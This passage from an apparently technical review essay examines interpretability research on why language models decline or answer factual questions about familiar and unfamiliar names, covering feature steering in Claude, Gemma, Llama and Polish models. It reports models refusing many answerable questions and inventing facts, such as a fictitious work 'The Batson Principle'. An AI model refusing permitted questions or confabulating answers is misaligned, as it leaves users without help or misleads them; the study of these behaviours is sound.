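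The reverse intervention worked less well. Inhibiting the known-answer features on the Jordan prompt reactivated the other two groups, one to 30% of its level on the Batkin prompt and the other to 300%, but the model did not give its usual apology. The replies "Hypothetical" and "Underspecified" could be attempts to express doubt in a single word, as the prompt required, although the same instruction had not prevented a full apology for Batkin. "Playoffs" doesn't express doubt. The model stopped giving the right answer, but these replies could also result from pushing the model outside its normal range.

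Inhibiting the unknown-name features on the Batkin prompt almost eliminated the refusal and reduced the "can't answer" features to 7% of their original activity. This doesn't show that the chat features can't sustain the default alone, because inhibition at a strength of −20× does more than remove the unknown-name features' support. In the toy model, their contribution falls from 0.4 to 0.4 × (−20) = −8, which would suppress the default response however strong the chat drive was. Setting them to zero would leave *D* at 0.6 and show how much the chat features contribute, but Lindsey and colleagues do not report that experiment.

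The toy model predicts that activating the same features on the Jordan prompt would produce a very strong refusal, with *D* = 0.6 + 0.4 × 20 − 1.5 = 7.1. But Claude still answered "Basketball" with 99% probability, and stronger steering broke the language model before it produced a refusal.

This result counts against one rival explanation, in which a detector for unfamiliar names controls the refusal and familiarity matters only by keeping that detector inactive. If that were right, turning the detector on should have made the model decline. The result is also a problem for the circuit that Lindsey and colleagues propose, because the positive edge from unknown-name features to "can't answer" features should have had some effect at this strength. Perhaps the known-answer features block that edge in a way that a simple sum can't represent, or perhaps the unknown-name features track something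 other than unfamiliarity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that their features and connections capture only part of the mechanism.

Evidence from another model suggests that the high steering strengths mentioned earlier are a serious limitation. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) examined published features for known and unknown entities in Google's Gemma 2 2B. Steering the unknown-entity feature made the model decline more often only when they pushed the feature beyond its natural range. When they copied the feature's natural value from a question about an unknown entity into a matching question about a known one, they reproduced only a small fraction of the normal difference in declining between the two questions.

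A separately fitted direction for refusal did have an effect at natural values, so Che and Li's method can detect a feature's influence. The equivalent test in Claude would set the known-answer features on the Batkin prompt to the values they have on the Jordan prompt. If the model then named a sport, that would be better evidence than the +5× result that these features control the decision in normal use. If it didn't, the result would be harder to interpret, because features specific to Michael Jordan also suppress the default and the test wouldn't copy them.

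### A second unfamiliar name

Lindsey and colleagues found a similar circuit when they asked the model to name one paper by Josh Batson. Unlike Michael Batkin, Batson is a real researcher, and he co-wrote the Claude study. The model replied that it couldn't confidently name a specific paper of his. The "can't answer" features again promoted this reply. They received input from assistant features and from two features that appear to represent unknown names. None of the known-answer features from the Jordan prompt were active.

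With those features activated at +5×, the model described Batson as a researcher who had written several papers, but still declined to give a title. At +15×, it called him an American author and invented a famous work, "The Batson Principle", about ethical decision-making in business. The same known-answer features can therefore override a refusal on a different topic and without the one-word instruction, so the Batkin result is less likely to have depended on something specific to sports.

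In the figures from Lindsey and colleagues, the unknown-name and "can't answer" groups had already fallen to 10% or less at +5×, but the model's intermediate reply still declined to name a paper. Something outside these groups must have contributed to that refusal. The graph explains the first token of the original apology, but a model that begins its reply differently can still decline a few words later through another mechanism.

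### How the case does on the four tests

A default-and-inhibit circuit should pass the four tests set out earlier. The Claude study ran two of them, and the circuit clearly passed one and partially passed the other.

Lindsey and colleagues did not test neutral inputs. The Batson graph also has positive edges from general chat features, but its prompt contains an unfamiliar name, so the graph can't show whether chat context alone would activate the default.

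The evidence that known-answer features suppress the response is much better. The Jordan graph contains the negative edges, and raising the features' activation lowered that of the "can't answer" group and changed the reply on both the Batkin and Batson prompts. This is the best-supported part of the circuit, although the published effects required several times the ordinary activation.

Removing the suppressor only partly restored the response. On the Jordan prompt, the suppressed groups became active again, but the model did not give its usual refusal. The intervention also did much more than remove the suppressor, and the toy detector showed that steering as strong as −20× could raise the response even in a circuit with no active default. Lindsey and colleagues eventually got a refusal on the Karpathy prompt by inhibiting the same kind of features, which makes the Jordan result look less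 like an isolated failure. But that intervention also used large negative strengths.

Nobody ablated the general chat features, which drive the default, on the Batkin prompt to check whether the model would then name a sport. The "Pickleball" completion is a rough substitute for that test because it removes the chat format, but it also changes the wording and drops the request for a one-word answer. Lindsey and colleagues don't report what the "can't answer" features did on the "Pickleball" prompt.

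### How many default circuits are there?

Among the structures that recur across their graphs, Lindsey and colleagues report "several instances of circuits that appear active 'by default' in certain contexts". The two they name are the connection from assistant features to "can't answer" features and the connection from general name features to unknown-name features.

Both connections come from the same case study, where they are the two stacked defaults in a single circuit. The first appears on two prompts, Batkin and Batson, but the description of the second relies on the Batkin prompt alone. The generalisation is therefore based on two connections in one model. They are enough for what Lindsey and colleagues call an existence proof, meaning evidence that a mechanism operates in a particular context, but too few to establish a common motif.

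Two other findings in the same study look related, though the paragraph on default circuits doesn't list them. The first is that the main reward-model feature described earlier is active in almost any chat, but it belongs to a specially trained model and has no known suppressor. The second is that when Claude 3.5 Haiku completes sentences about opposites, features for English quotation marks suppress other features that make the English word "large" less likely and its equivalents in other languages more likely. Lindsey and colleagues take this as a sign that English is the default output language. But the English features here remove an obstacle to an English answer, and the study doesn't test whether the output would still be English without them.

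### Evidence from other models

A limited search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no replication of the complete circuit in another model. A replication would need to show that general chat features drive a refusal, that familiar-name features suppress it, and that the refusal returns when the suppression ends. Claude's weights are private, so other groups can't repeat the original experiments, but Anthropic's open-source tracing library makes a comparable study possible on open models. Studies so far have tested individual parts of the circuit, and several results conflict with the original findings.

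*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) tests Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 784 factual questions. The questions covered well-known facts, obscure facts that were probably in the training data, and events after the training data ended. All 147 refusals were on questions about these later events. The model answered about two-thirds of the 153 obscure questions incorrectly and refused none of them. Kazei concludes that a cue about the training cutoff, rather than the model's own uncertainty, triggers refusals.

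That behaviour resembles a detector, with answering as the default, but it isn't decisive because the obscure questions often mention familiar things. For example, when the question is who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony, a circuit like Claude's could recognise the award and suppress a default refusal even if the model couldn't name the winner. Still, if a model never declines an obscure question, any default refusal it has must be weak in practice.

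One of Kazei's interventions is consistent with the Claude results. Pushing Qwen's activations away from refusal turned most refusals into made-up answers and left correct answers intact. Both models can therefore produce an unsupported answer once the refusal is removed. The results differ on what activates the refusal. Nguyen and colleagues likewise found that, across ten open models, components favouring an answer act early and those favouring abstention act later as a correction.

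*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a direction that perfectly separates questions about invented entities, such as the capital of "Norlandia", from questions about real ones. The direction lowered the logits of refusal tokens and pushed the output towards an invented answer, which conflicts more directly with the findings in Claude, where the corresponding features promote a refusal. The measurement covers only the direction's immediate contribution to the output at layer 25, so it doesn't rule out an earlier route from unfamiliarity to refusal. It does show that a model can represent a name as fake without that representation favouring a refusal.

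Che and Li cite an experiment by Vicentino in which ablating several entity features in a Qwen model increased hallucination, as the Claude circuit would predict if those features supported declining. Steering a single feature did not improve the model's calibration, the match between its confidence and its accuracy. The experiment is evidence that entity features affect whether the model answers, but it doesn't identify a default that they suppress.

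## How models mark a name as known or unknown

Claude's unknown-name features have close counterparts in open models, where researchers can test them on thousands of names instead of two or three. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that some features in Google's Gemma 2 2B and 9B are active almost only on names the model can recall facts about, and others almost only on names it can't. They repeated the main experiments on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Steering these features changes how often the chat models decline to answer, but the pattern differs from Claude's, and part of the effect seems to depend on attention.

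### Finding the features

Ferrando and colleagues took 34,734 names of basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, an open database, along with facts such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They had each model complete sentences stating these facts. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded names for which it got exactly one right. The labels contain some errors, since a model can guess a fact about an unfamiliar city, or recognize a player but get the tested facts wrong.

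The researchers ran sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at the last token of each name and gave every feature a separation score:

score = share of unknown names on which the feature is active − share of known names on which it is active

A feature active on 70% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.65. Reversing the subtraction gives the score for a known-entity feature. To find features that work for any kind of name, they ranked features by their lowest score across the four entity types and chose the top one. The best candidates were in the middle layers, with scores peaking around layer 9 in Gemma 2 2B.

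The top known-entity feature in that model activates on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". The unknown-entity feature activates on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The altered titles contain only ordinary words, so misspelling alone can't explain why the unknown-entity feature activates.

Ferrando and colleagues also tested whether the features track how predictable a token is, since the end of a famous name is easy to guess from its beginning. On ordinary web text, the correlation between a feature's activity and the token's probability was at most 0.067 for each of the six features, two in each of the three models. Tokens on which the unknown-entity features were active did tend to be less probable, so predictability may play a small part.

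To keep only features specific to names, the researchers excluded any that were active on more than 2% of random tokens. This filter would have removed a default feature that is active on all text until something suppresses it. The method could still find a narrower default, active on any name the model does not recognise, which is how Lindsey and colleagues describe the unknown-name features in Claude.

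### Steering towards and away from refusal

To measure knowledge refusals, Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat models questions about unknown names and searched the replies for stock phrases about lacking information. Without steering, Gemma 2 2B declined some questions about each of the four entity types. Steering with the unknown-entity feature raised the refusal rate to nearly 100% for all four, while steering with the known-entity feature lowered it only slightly. As a control, they steered with ten random features at the same layer and strength.

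The researchers also edited the model's weights so that no component could write the unknown-entity direction into the residual stream, which sharply reduced refusals. This is better evidence than the steering result, which depended on adding vectors about twice as long as the residual stream vector itself.

A published series of replies about one player, Leo Barnhorst, shows the problem with such strengths. Without steering, Gemma 2 2B invented a birthplace for him. It declined to answer at a strength of 200, but at 500, within the range of 400 to 550 used for the main results, it called him a professional soccer player. Che and Li found that setting an entity feature in the same model to natural values reproduces little of the normal difference in refusals. Their finding is therefore a serious objection to the near-100% figure. It is a weaker objection to the weight edit, which removes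 the direction at every layer and position, because Che and Li changed only one feature.

In Claude, raising the known-answer features overrode a refusal, but raising the unknown-name features did not produce one. Gemma 2 2B showed almost the reverse pattern, with a large effect on refusals from the unknown-entity feature and a small one from the known-entity feature. A low starting rate of refusal could hide some of the known-entity feature's effect, because it leaves little room for refusals to fall. But Llama 3.1 8B refused most questions about unknown names to begin with, and its known-entity feature still did not reduce refusals.

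If familiarity suppresses a default refusal in these models, this feature is either a weak suppressor or one of many.

### The route through attention

The entity features also affect how well a model retrieves facts. When Gemma 2 completes a sentence about a famous player, early attention heads gather the parts of the name at its last token. Later heads, which Ferrando and colleagues call attribute-extraction heads, copy facts from that token to the position where the model produces its answer. Given "Kawhi Leonard", two such heads in Gemma 2 2B promote words including "NBA", "Clippers" and "Raptors".

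These heads attend more strongly to known names than to unknown ones. To test whether the entity features contribute to this, the researchers steered the last token of the name with each feature and measured the heads' attention to it. The unknown-entity feature reduced attention even to famous names, and the known-entity feature increased it even to unknown ones.

Ferrando and colleagues suggest that the features act through the "keys" that heads use to decide where to attend. A head scores a token by multiplying a query vector *q* from the current position with a key computed from the token's residual stream vector *x*:

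score = *q* · (*W*key *x*)

Steering adds *α* *d* to *x*, where *d* is the feature's direction. Ignoring the rescaling that models apply before each layer, the score changes by

*α* × (*q* · *W*key *d*)

If the term in brackets is negative for a head, adding the unknown-entity direction lowers that head's attention to the name, so the head copies less of what the model has stored about the name.

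The researchers compared the effect with that of ten random features, using 100 prompts in each comparison. The table gives the number of comparisons in which the entity feature had a significantly larger effect in the expected direction.

| Model | Known-entity feature raises attention | Unknown-entity feature lowers attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
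| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The weak result for Gemma 2 9B applies only to its top-ranked unknown-entity feature. The second-ranked feature passed nine of the ten comparisons. In the Gemma models, these tests used a strength of 100, at most a quarter of the strength used to change refusals, so their results depend less on extreme values.

In the toy model, the attention route makes the answer score depend on familiarity and leaves the default response *D* unchanged. This is the design without suppression described earlier. With a negative edge onto a "can't answer" feature, familiarity instead lowers *D* and doesn't change the answer score.

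One model could use both mechanisms. Suppose an unfamiliar name leaves *D* at 1 because nothing suppresses it, and also lowers the answer score from 0.7 to 0.3 because the heads retrieve less. The answer score minus *D* then falls from −0.3 to −0.7, so the model declines by a wider margin. An attribution graph with frozen attention would show the effect on *D* but not the effect on the answer score.

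It is still unclear how much the attention route contributes to refusals. In the refusal experiments, Ferrando and colleagues steered both the last token of the name and the tokens that close the user's message, just before the reply. A vector added at those later tokens could promote a refusal directly, without changing how the model retrieves facts. Steering only the name, once with attention frozen and once without, would separate the two effects. Poor retrieval might also produce a guess rather than a refusal.

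### What pretraining and finetuning each contribute

The sparse autoencoders were trained on the base versions of Gemma 2, using only pretraining data. The features they found also affect refusals in the chat version, even though developers add refusal behaviour during finetuning. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that finetuning probably repurposed an existing mechanism. The mechanism is plausibly useful in the base model too, because different words tend to follow famous and obscure names.

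On this account, Claude's two stacked defaults could have different origins, with the one for names coming from pretraining and the one for questions in a chat coming from finetuning. The pretraining origin is better supported by the Gemma experiments, which show that a base model already separates known from unknown names. The experiments don't identify anything that keeps a refusal active by default in the chat model.

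Developers also differ in how they teach the connection. Google's report on Gemma 2 mentions training examples that encourage refusals to reduce hallucinations. According to Kazei, Llama 3's finetuning was more targeted and included a stage that generated refusals for questions the model had answered confidently and incorrectly. Such training rewards a model for linking refusal to whatever internal signal best predicts its errors, which may be why Llama 3.1 8B declined so often before any steering. Without suitable training, the signal can exist but have almost no effect on refusals, as in several of the Polish models discussed next.

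### Familiarity as a matter of degree

Ferrando and colleagues removed borderline names from their data, so their method favours features that separate clearly known names from clearly unknown ones. Two later studies by Grzegorz Brzezinka examined the cases in between.

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) examined four versions of Bielik, a family of Polish chat models, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The study used athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 famous, 42 real but obscure and 42 invented names of each type. It tested the idea that recalling knowledge activates a compact set of neurons, whereas an unfamiliar name produces more diffuse activity. If *a*(*i*) is the activation of neuron *i* in one MLP sublayer, the neuron's share of the total and the concentration of the whole sublayer are

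*p*(*i*) = *a*(*i*)² / sum of all *a*(*j*)²

concentration = sum of all *p*(*i*)²

Activity confined to one neuron has a concentration of 1, while activity spread evenly over four neurons has a concentration of 4 × (1/4)² = 0.25. The study measured concentration and a related entropy score at the last token of a question such as "Who is Robert Lewandowski?", before the model began to answer.

For athletes, the better of the two measures separated famous from invented names with an AUROC of 0.946 to 0.984, depending on the model. AUROC is the probability that a measure ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Because the study chose the best layer and measure after seeing the results, it repeated the whole search with shuffled labels. Only 5% of the shuffled searches gave an AUROC above about 0.71. The number of tokens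 in a name gave an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.68.

The signal also separated famous athletes from obscure real ones, with an AUROC of 0.971 or higher, so it isn't just a response to made-up words. It separated obscure real names from invented ones less well, with AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.82. The study reports each AUROC as a distance from chance in either direction, so these figures show that the pattern of activity differs with familiarity, but not that famous names always produce the more concentrated activity.

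*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) then replaced the three groups with a scale. The new set had 240 invented names and 1,200 real Polish names, which were divided into ten equal bands by their Polish Wikipedia page views over 12 months. For each of twelve models from four families, Brzezinka trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input, to tell names in the top three bands from invented ones. He then checked whether the probe's score rose with page views across all the real names.

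It did in the Polish models, with average rank correlations of 0.35 to 0.57 for Bielik and 0.28 to 0.36 for PLLuM, a family built mostly by training existing models further on Polish text. For the multilingual Gemma-4 and Qwen3 models, the correlations were between −0.01 and 0.11. Model size doesn't explain the gap, since Qwen3's correlations stayed close to zero from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

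Exposure to Polish text is a better explanation. The correlation was 0.10 for Mistral-NeMo-12B and 0.28 for the PLLuM model built from it. It was 0.19 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.36 for its PLLuM version. However, the PLLuM versions were also instruction-tuned, so Polish text may not account for the entire rise.

A score that rises with popularity can still come from a yes-or-no signal. In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, Li and Shi (2026) asked 36 models about 4,685 people, tools and other named things, and judged only whether each model stated a specific, correct fact. Although each judgement was binary, the share of models that did so ranged from almost zero for invented people to 100% for the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton.

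The same could be true inside one model. An average familiarity of 0.5 in a popularity band could mean that every name is half familiar, or that half the names are fully familiar and the rest not at all. The distribution of scores within each band would distinguish these cases better than an average or a correlation. A pilot for Brzezinka's study provides some evidence that familiarity is graded, because the familiarity score still correlated with page views among the famous names alone.

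### Whether degrees of familiarity affect refusals

Gemma-4-12B was the only model in Brzezinka's comparison that declined questions by itself, so he used it to test whether familiarity controls refusals. He computed a familiarity direction at layer 30 as the difference between the averages for famous and unfamiliar athletes, the same method used to find a refusal direction. He then steered the model with this direction while it wrote its answers.

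The effect was large and steady in both directions. Pushing famous names towards the unfamiliar end raised refusals from 24% to 100%. Pushing obscure and invented names towards the familiar end lowered refusals from 73% to zero, and the model then made up biographies. The added vector was about 39% as long as the residual stream vector when refusals reached 100%, and about 13% as long when they reached zero, both much smaller proportions than in the Gemma 2 experiments. Random vectors of the same length never produced a refusal, but they garbled the text, so they are a rather crude control.

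In Brzezinka's experiment, steering towards familiarity was enough to eliminate refusal, which steering single known-entity features in Gemma 2 and Llama did not do. His direction may capture a suppressor spread over many features, but steering along it can't separate the effect of adding familiarity from that of removing unfamiliarity. He also steered every position during generation and tested the direction on the same athletes used to compute it. He therefore doesn't claim that the model's ordinary judgement of familiarity produces refusals through this path.

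Without steering, Gemma-4-12B declined to describe some of the 42 famous athletes, mostly those with the lowest familiarity scores (AUROC 0.955). Among obscure and invented athletes, the score barely predicted which questions the model would decline. The toy model would produce this pattern if *K* varied among famous names but was close to zero for all the others.

Besides familiarity, the type of entity also seems to affect whether the model declines to answer. On the larger set of names, the model declined 52% to 64% of questions about real people, depending on their profession, but only 3% of questions about cities. In the toy model's terms, questions about people seem to have a stronger default drive.

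### Changing the language

If the signal represents familiarity with a name, it should persist when the language of the question changes. Brzezinka kept the Polish names and replaced the Polish wording around them with English. In four Bielik and two Gemma-4 models, probes trained on one language kept 96% to 101% of their AUROC when tested on the other.

The match was weaker for names the probes had not seen in training. Bielik's probes kept 98% to 100% of their performance on these names, but Gemma-4's kept only 74% to 93%. Both versions used the same names, so the experiment shows that the wording of the question matters little. It doesn't show that a model recognises a person whose name is written differently.

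An unreviewed forum post tested this harder case with a few English and Arabic prompts on the base version of Gemma 2 2B. The model's predictions differed between famous and invented names in both languages. Thousands of transcoder features were active for Michael Jordan but not for Michael Batkin, and adding them to the Batkin prompt raised the probability of "basketball" from 3.4% to 12.5%. A similar transfer in Arabic worked at normal strength but failed at double strength.

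We can learn little about recognition from this, because the features active only for Jordan include his association with basketball, so adding them supplies the answer as well as the familiarity. The post also identified 106 features active for three famous people and for none of the invented ones, but removing them affected the answer less than removing a larger number of random features. These results justify repeating the experiment properly, but they are at most weak evidence that recognition works the same way across languages.

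### Default, detected property or end of a scale

A model could treat every name as unknown by default until familiarity suppresses that state, detect that a particular name is unknown, or place names on a graded scale with unknown names at the low end. As the toy model showed, a default and a detector can be indistinguishable, but they lead to different predictions when the detector relies on positive cues, such as an odd spelling or an implausible combination of words.

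| Type of name | Default that familiarity suppresses | Property detected from positive cues | End of a graded scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare but real | "Unknown" unless the model recognises it | "Unknown" only if the name contains a cue | Somewhere in between, depending on exposure |
| Misspelt famous name | "Unknown" if the error prevents recognition | "Unknown" because of the error, even if the model still recognises the name | More or less familiar, depending on the resemblance |
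| Invented | Same as a real name the model never learned | More strongly "unknown" if it looks invented | At the far end, with real names the model never learned |

Rare names have been tested most thoroughly, and the Polish results favour a graded scale, although the doubt about averages still applies. The evidence on misspelt names is limited to a few examples. One is "Michael Joordan", which activates the unknown-entity feature, but this is consistent with all three accounts. A more useful test would be to misspell many famous names by varying amounts and measure both the known-entity and unknown-entity features, to see whether they are ever active together.

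Evidence is mixed on whether models distinguish invented names from obscure real ones. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* could partly separate the two using activations, so the activations contain either a cue that a name is invented or slight familiarity with the real names. But in a further test, Gemma-4-12B declined to answer for 28 of 42 obscure athletes and 24 of 42 invented ones. If it declined because it detected that a name was invented, it should have declined more often for the invented names.

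Ferrando and colleagues provide the best evidence against a simple default, although they collected it for another purpose. If the unknown-entity feature were active on every name unless the known-entity feature suppressed it, nearly every name should activate one of the two. Ferrando and colleagues measured both features on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. In Gemma 2 2B, the known-entity feature was active on 6% of the titles and the unknown-entity feature on 53%, so at least 41% activated neither. The minimum is 23% for Gemma 2 9B and about 11% for Llama 3.1 8B.

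Other familiarity features might have suppressed the unknown-entity feature on those titles, many of which probably consist of common phrases or repeat the names of older songs. A simpler explanation is that familiarity is graded. Suppose it runs from 0 to 1, with the unknown-entity feature active below 0.3 and the known-entity feature active above 0.6. A title at 0.45 would then activate neither feature, without any suppression.

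The steering experiments in Gemma 2 and Llama measured refusals and attention. They did not test whether the unknown-entity feature becomes active on a famous name when the known-entity features are set to zero, so it is still unclear whether the known-entity features suppress it.

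## Why models answer when they do not know

If a familiar name suppresses a model's default refusal, the model should hallucinate most readily about people it has heard of but knows little about. Lindsey and colleagues found such a case in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Asked to name one paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a well-known deep-learning paper he did not write. Experiments on open models suggest instead that models answer by default, and that the tendency to decline is a late correction that often fails.

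### A familiar name and a wrong answer

Several of the known-answer and known-entity features from the Michael Jordan prompt were also active on the Karpathy prompt, though more weakly. They suppressed the unknown-name and "can't answer" features. When the researchers substantially inhibited these known-answer and known-entity features, the unknown-name and "can't answer" features became more active and Claude eventually refused.

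Lindsey and colleagues suggest that recognising Karpathy's name was enough to suppress Claude's refusal, even though the model didn't know the answer. The answer pathway then produced a reasonable guess, since Karpathy is known for deep learning and the ImageNet paper is famous in that field. On this account, the error lies in the decision to answer, after which the model can do no better than guess a plausible title.

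Weak activity in the known-answer features can't be the whole explanation, because they were also partly active on the Batkin prompt and Claude still declined. The features may have been more active for Karpathy than for Batkin. Features specific to Karpathy might also have suppressed the refusal, or the answer pathway might have been stronger because one famous paper stood out.

A better test would ask the model several questions about the same famous person, some it can answer and some it can't. If the known-answer features are equally active on both kinds, they track familiarity with the person. If they are weaker on the questions the model gets wrong, they carry some information about the answer itself.

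Other studies also find that familiarity with a name is distinct from knowledge about it. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, the pattern of neuron activity that separated famous from obscure names tracked familiarity rather than factual reliability, and a smaller check on two Gemma-4 models gave qualitatively the same result. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise a specific person for 14–20% of made-up names. These claims are model outputs, so they don't show that any internal familiarity signal was active.

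*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) asked models to choose which of two scientists fitted a description. In every configuration, models erred less often when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. For one GPT configuration, the error rate was 8.2% in those cases and 13.5% in the others. The study attributes errors to specific associations, such as a link between a scientist and an institution or field, that override the detail the question depends on.

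This finding is compatible with the Claude account, because the models had to pick a name. The finding is about which answer a model gives, whereas the known-answer features affect whether it answers at all. In the Karpathy case, his association with deep learning could explain which paper Claude named, and Claude's familiarity with him could explain why it named one.

### The margin between answering and declining

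Nguyen and colleagues studied unanswerable questions in ten chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. They describe hallucination as "unsupported commitment", meaning that a model answers despite internal signs that it shouldn't. They use the margin introduced earlier, which is the highest logit among answering tokens minus the highest among declining tokens. Seventeen tokens count as declining, including "Sorry", "Unfortunately" and "Unable", and all others count as answering.

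Because the residual stream is a sum, the margin splits into one contribution from each attention head and MLP sublayer:

margin = constant + sum over components *k* of *d* · *c*(*k*)

Here *c*(*k*) is the vector that component *k* adds at the last token of the prompt. The vector *d* is the difference between the output vectors of the best answering token and the best declining token. A positive contribution favours answering over declining. The formula counts only direct contributions, so an early component's contribution excludes the effect of any later component it activates.

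The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions reasonably well, with a mean AUROC of 0.811 and a low of 0.640 across 30 combinations of model and benchmark. Even so, the models leaned towards answering on 27% of unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that hallucination is a failure of control rather than of knowledge, because the model contains the information it needs to decline.

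An average AUROC doesn't show that the signal is present on the questions models get wrong. It could be strong on the unanswerable questions they decline and missing from those they answer. Nguyen and colleagues provide better evidence with a classifier trained on the components' separate contributions. It chose correctly between answering and declining 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the margin.

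Most of that gain came from fewer unnecessary refusals, which fell from 32.0% to 12.7% of answerable questions. The published figures imply that the share of unanswerable questions that were answered fell only from about 30% to about 25%. On KUQ, a set of questions with no definitive answer, this share fell from about 35% to about 8%, but on the other two benchmarks it barely fell or even rose. The models therefore seem to contain unused information about whether a KUQ question is answerable, although the classifier may partly have learned how open research questions are usually worded.

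The models also answered and declined at quite different rates on the three benchmarks. The table averages the rates Nguyen and colleagues report for the ten models.

| Benchmark | Why some questions have no answer | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| KUQ | Nobody knows, as with unsolved problems and future events | 33% | 24% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | The accompanying passage doesn't support an answer | 39% | 22% |
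| MuSiQue | A document needed for one step of the reasoning is missing | 10% | 42% |

The models declined many questions that have answers, which suggests that answering is not a strong general default. This was especially common on MuSiQue, where Llama 3.1 8B declined 74% of the answerable questions and answered only 1.6% of the unanswerable ones. On KUQ, some refusals of answerable questions may have been honest, because the model may not have known the answers.

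In both examples that Nguyen and colleagues examine in detail, a model answers an "unanswerable" question without making anything up. One question asks whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. Llama 3.2 3B replied that data sharing and patient engagement can help, which is a sensible opinion about an open research question. The other question follows a passage about a Scottish election in which many of Labour's leading politicians lost their seats, and asks whose key figures returned to parliament. Ministral 3B corrected the false premise by replying that Labour's did not. The 27% figure therefore includes replies that most people wouldn't call hallucinations.

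The contributions in these two examples still show that some components pushed towards a refusal and others outweighed them. On the Scottish question, the components that Nguyen and colleagues identified as important contributed a total of −5.22, strongly favouring a refusal, but the overall margin was about +1.4. On the multiple sclerosis question, a single MLP sublayer contributed +8.27 to a margin of +7.94.

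### Early answers and late corrections

Nguyen and colleagues call the important components the Commit-Abstain Circuit. To find them, they selected 72 to 87 candidate components in each model and attached the adjustable gates described earlier. They then added pressure to close every gate and, separately, pressure to open every gate. Components whose gates stayed open under pressure to close count as answer-promoting, and those whose gates stayed closed under pressure to open count as abstention-promoting. The circuit contains a median of 5.2% of a model's components, and its contributions alone give the same sign as the full margin on 88.4% of questions.

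Answer-promoting components tended to come earlier than abstention-promoting ones, and outnumbered them in the first 60% of the network in all ten models. On average, abstention-promoting components came later by 14% of the network's depth in Llama 3.1 8B and 13% in Gemma 3 12B, but by only 2% in Gemma 3 4B.

The running total of contributions is better evidence that answering builds up first. On unanswerable questions, the total moved towards answering through the first 80% of the layers, whether or not the model eventually declined. It then dropped sharply for questions the model declined, but for those it answered, the total kept rising until about 90% of the way through the layers before falling. Nguyen and colleagues infer that models first build up a commitment to answer and then correct it, often by too little.

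This order is compatible with a default refusal. In the toy model, the answer score is 0.7 whether or not the model knows anything. If early layers produce that score and late layers subtract *D*, the running total rises to 0.7 on every question and then falls to −0.3 when *D* is 1. This happens whether *D* is active by default or only after the model detects something wrong with the question. The position of a refusal in the network therefore shows when it affects the output, but not what activates it.

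Testing answerable questions would help show whether the late layers contain a default that pushes towards declining on nearly every question and is weakened by a sign of knowledge, or a detector that pushes towards declining only when a question looks unanswerable. The late fall on questions that the models wrongly answered hints that some push towards declining is widespread, but all of those questions were unanswerable.

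### Removing either group leads to more answers

Removing the components that promote abstention had roughly the expected effect on average. Across all test questions, 17.1% changed from declining to answering and 7.8% from answering to declining. The questions that changed were mostly borderline, and the margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions almost as well as before.

Two models account for most of this average. In Llama 3.2 3B, 52.9% of questions changed from declining to answering, and in Phi-4-mini 44.8% did. In the other eight models, an average of about 9% changed from declining to answering and about 9% changed the other way, so removing these components did not make those models answer more often overall.

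Removing the answer-promoting components made the models decline less often, although it was expected to make them decline more often. The models switched from declining to answering on 31.7% of questions and from answering to declining on only 3.4%. Of the ten models, only Gemma 3 4B switched to declining more often than to answering. The AUROC fell by 0.17 on average, compared with about 0.07 when the same number of random components outside the circuit were removed. In Qwen 3.5 4B it fell from 0.73 to 0.40, which is worse than chance.

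Nguyen and colleagues take this as evidence that the answer-promoting components not only raise the margin but also maintain the difference between answerable and unanswerable questions, which collapses without them. The large fall in AUROC supports this interpretation, but it doesn't explain why the model then answers more often instead of refusing more often.

The labels may explain this. A component's role depends on the difference between its contributions on answerable and unanswerable questions. Suppose a component contributes −3 to the margin on unanswerable questions and −1 on answerable ones. It favours declining in both cases, but training would tend to keep its gate open because it lowers the margin most where the margin should be low. It would therefore be labelled answer-promoting, even though removing it would raise the margin by 3 on unanswerable questions.

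A component that carried Claude's "can't answer" features would probably receive the same label, because these features promote a refusal on unanswerable questions and do little on answerable ones, which again makes the difference positive. If the answer-promoting group includes many such components, removing it removes much of the model's tendency to decline. The awkward result would then be expected from either a default-and-inhibit circuit or a detector.

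Amplification shows that the group must be more mixed than this. When Nguyen and colleagues scaled up the answer-promoting components by a factor of up to 3, the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered rose from 29.6% to 41.8%, and the share of answerable questions that they declined fell from 32.0% to 21.0%. If these components mainly favoured declining, scaling them up should have made the models answer less often. The models therefore answered more often both when the researchers removed the group and when they strengthened it.

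Damage to the model could contribute to both results. Only 17 tokens count as declining, so a damaged model that begins its reply with an arbitrary word counts as answering. The margin closely matched the full reply in models without any intervention, but this may not hold after one. Reading the replies after each ablation would show whether the models were giving confident answers or producing nonsense.

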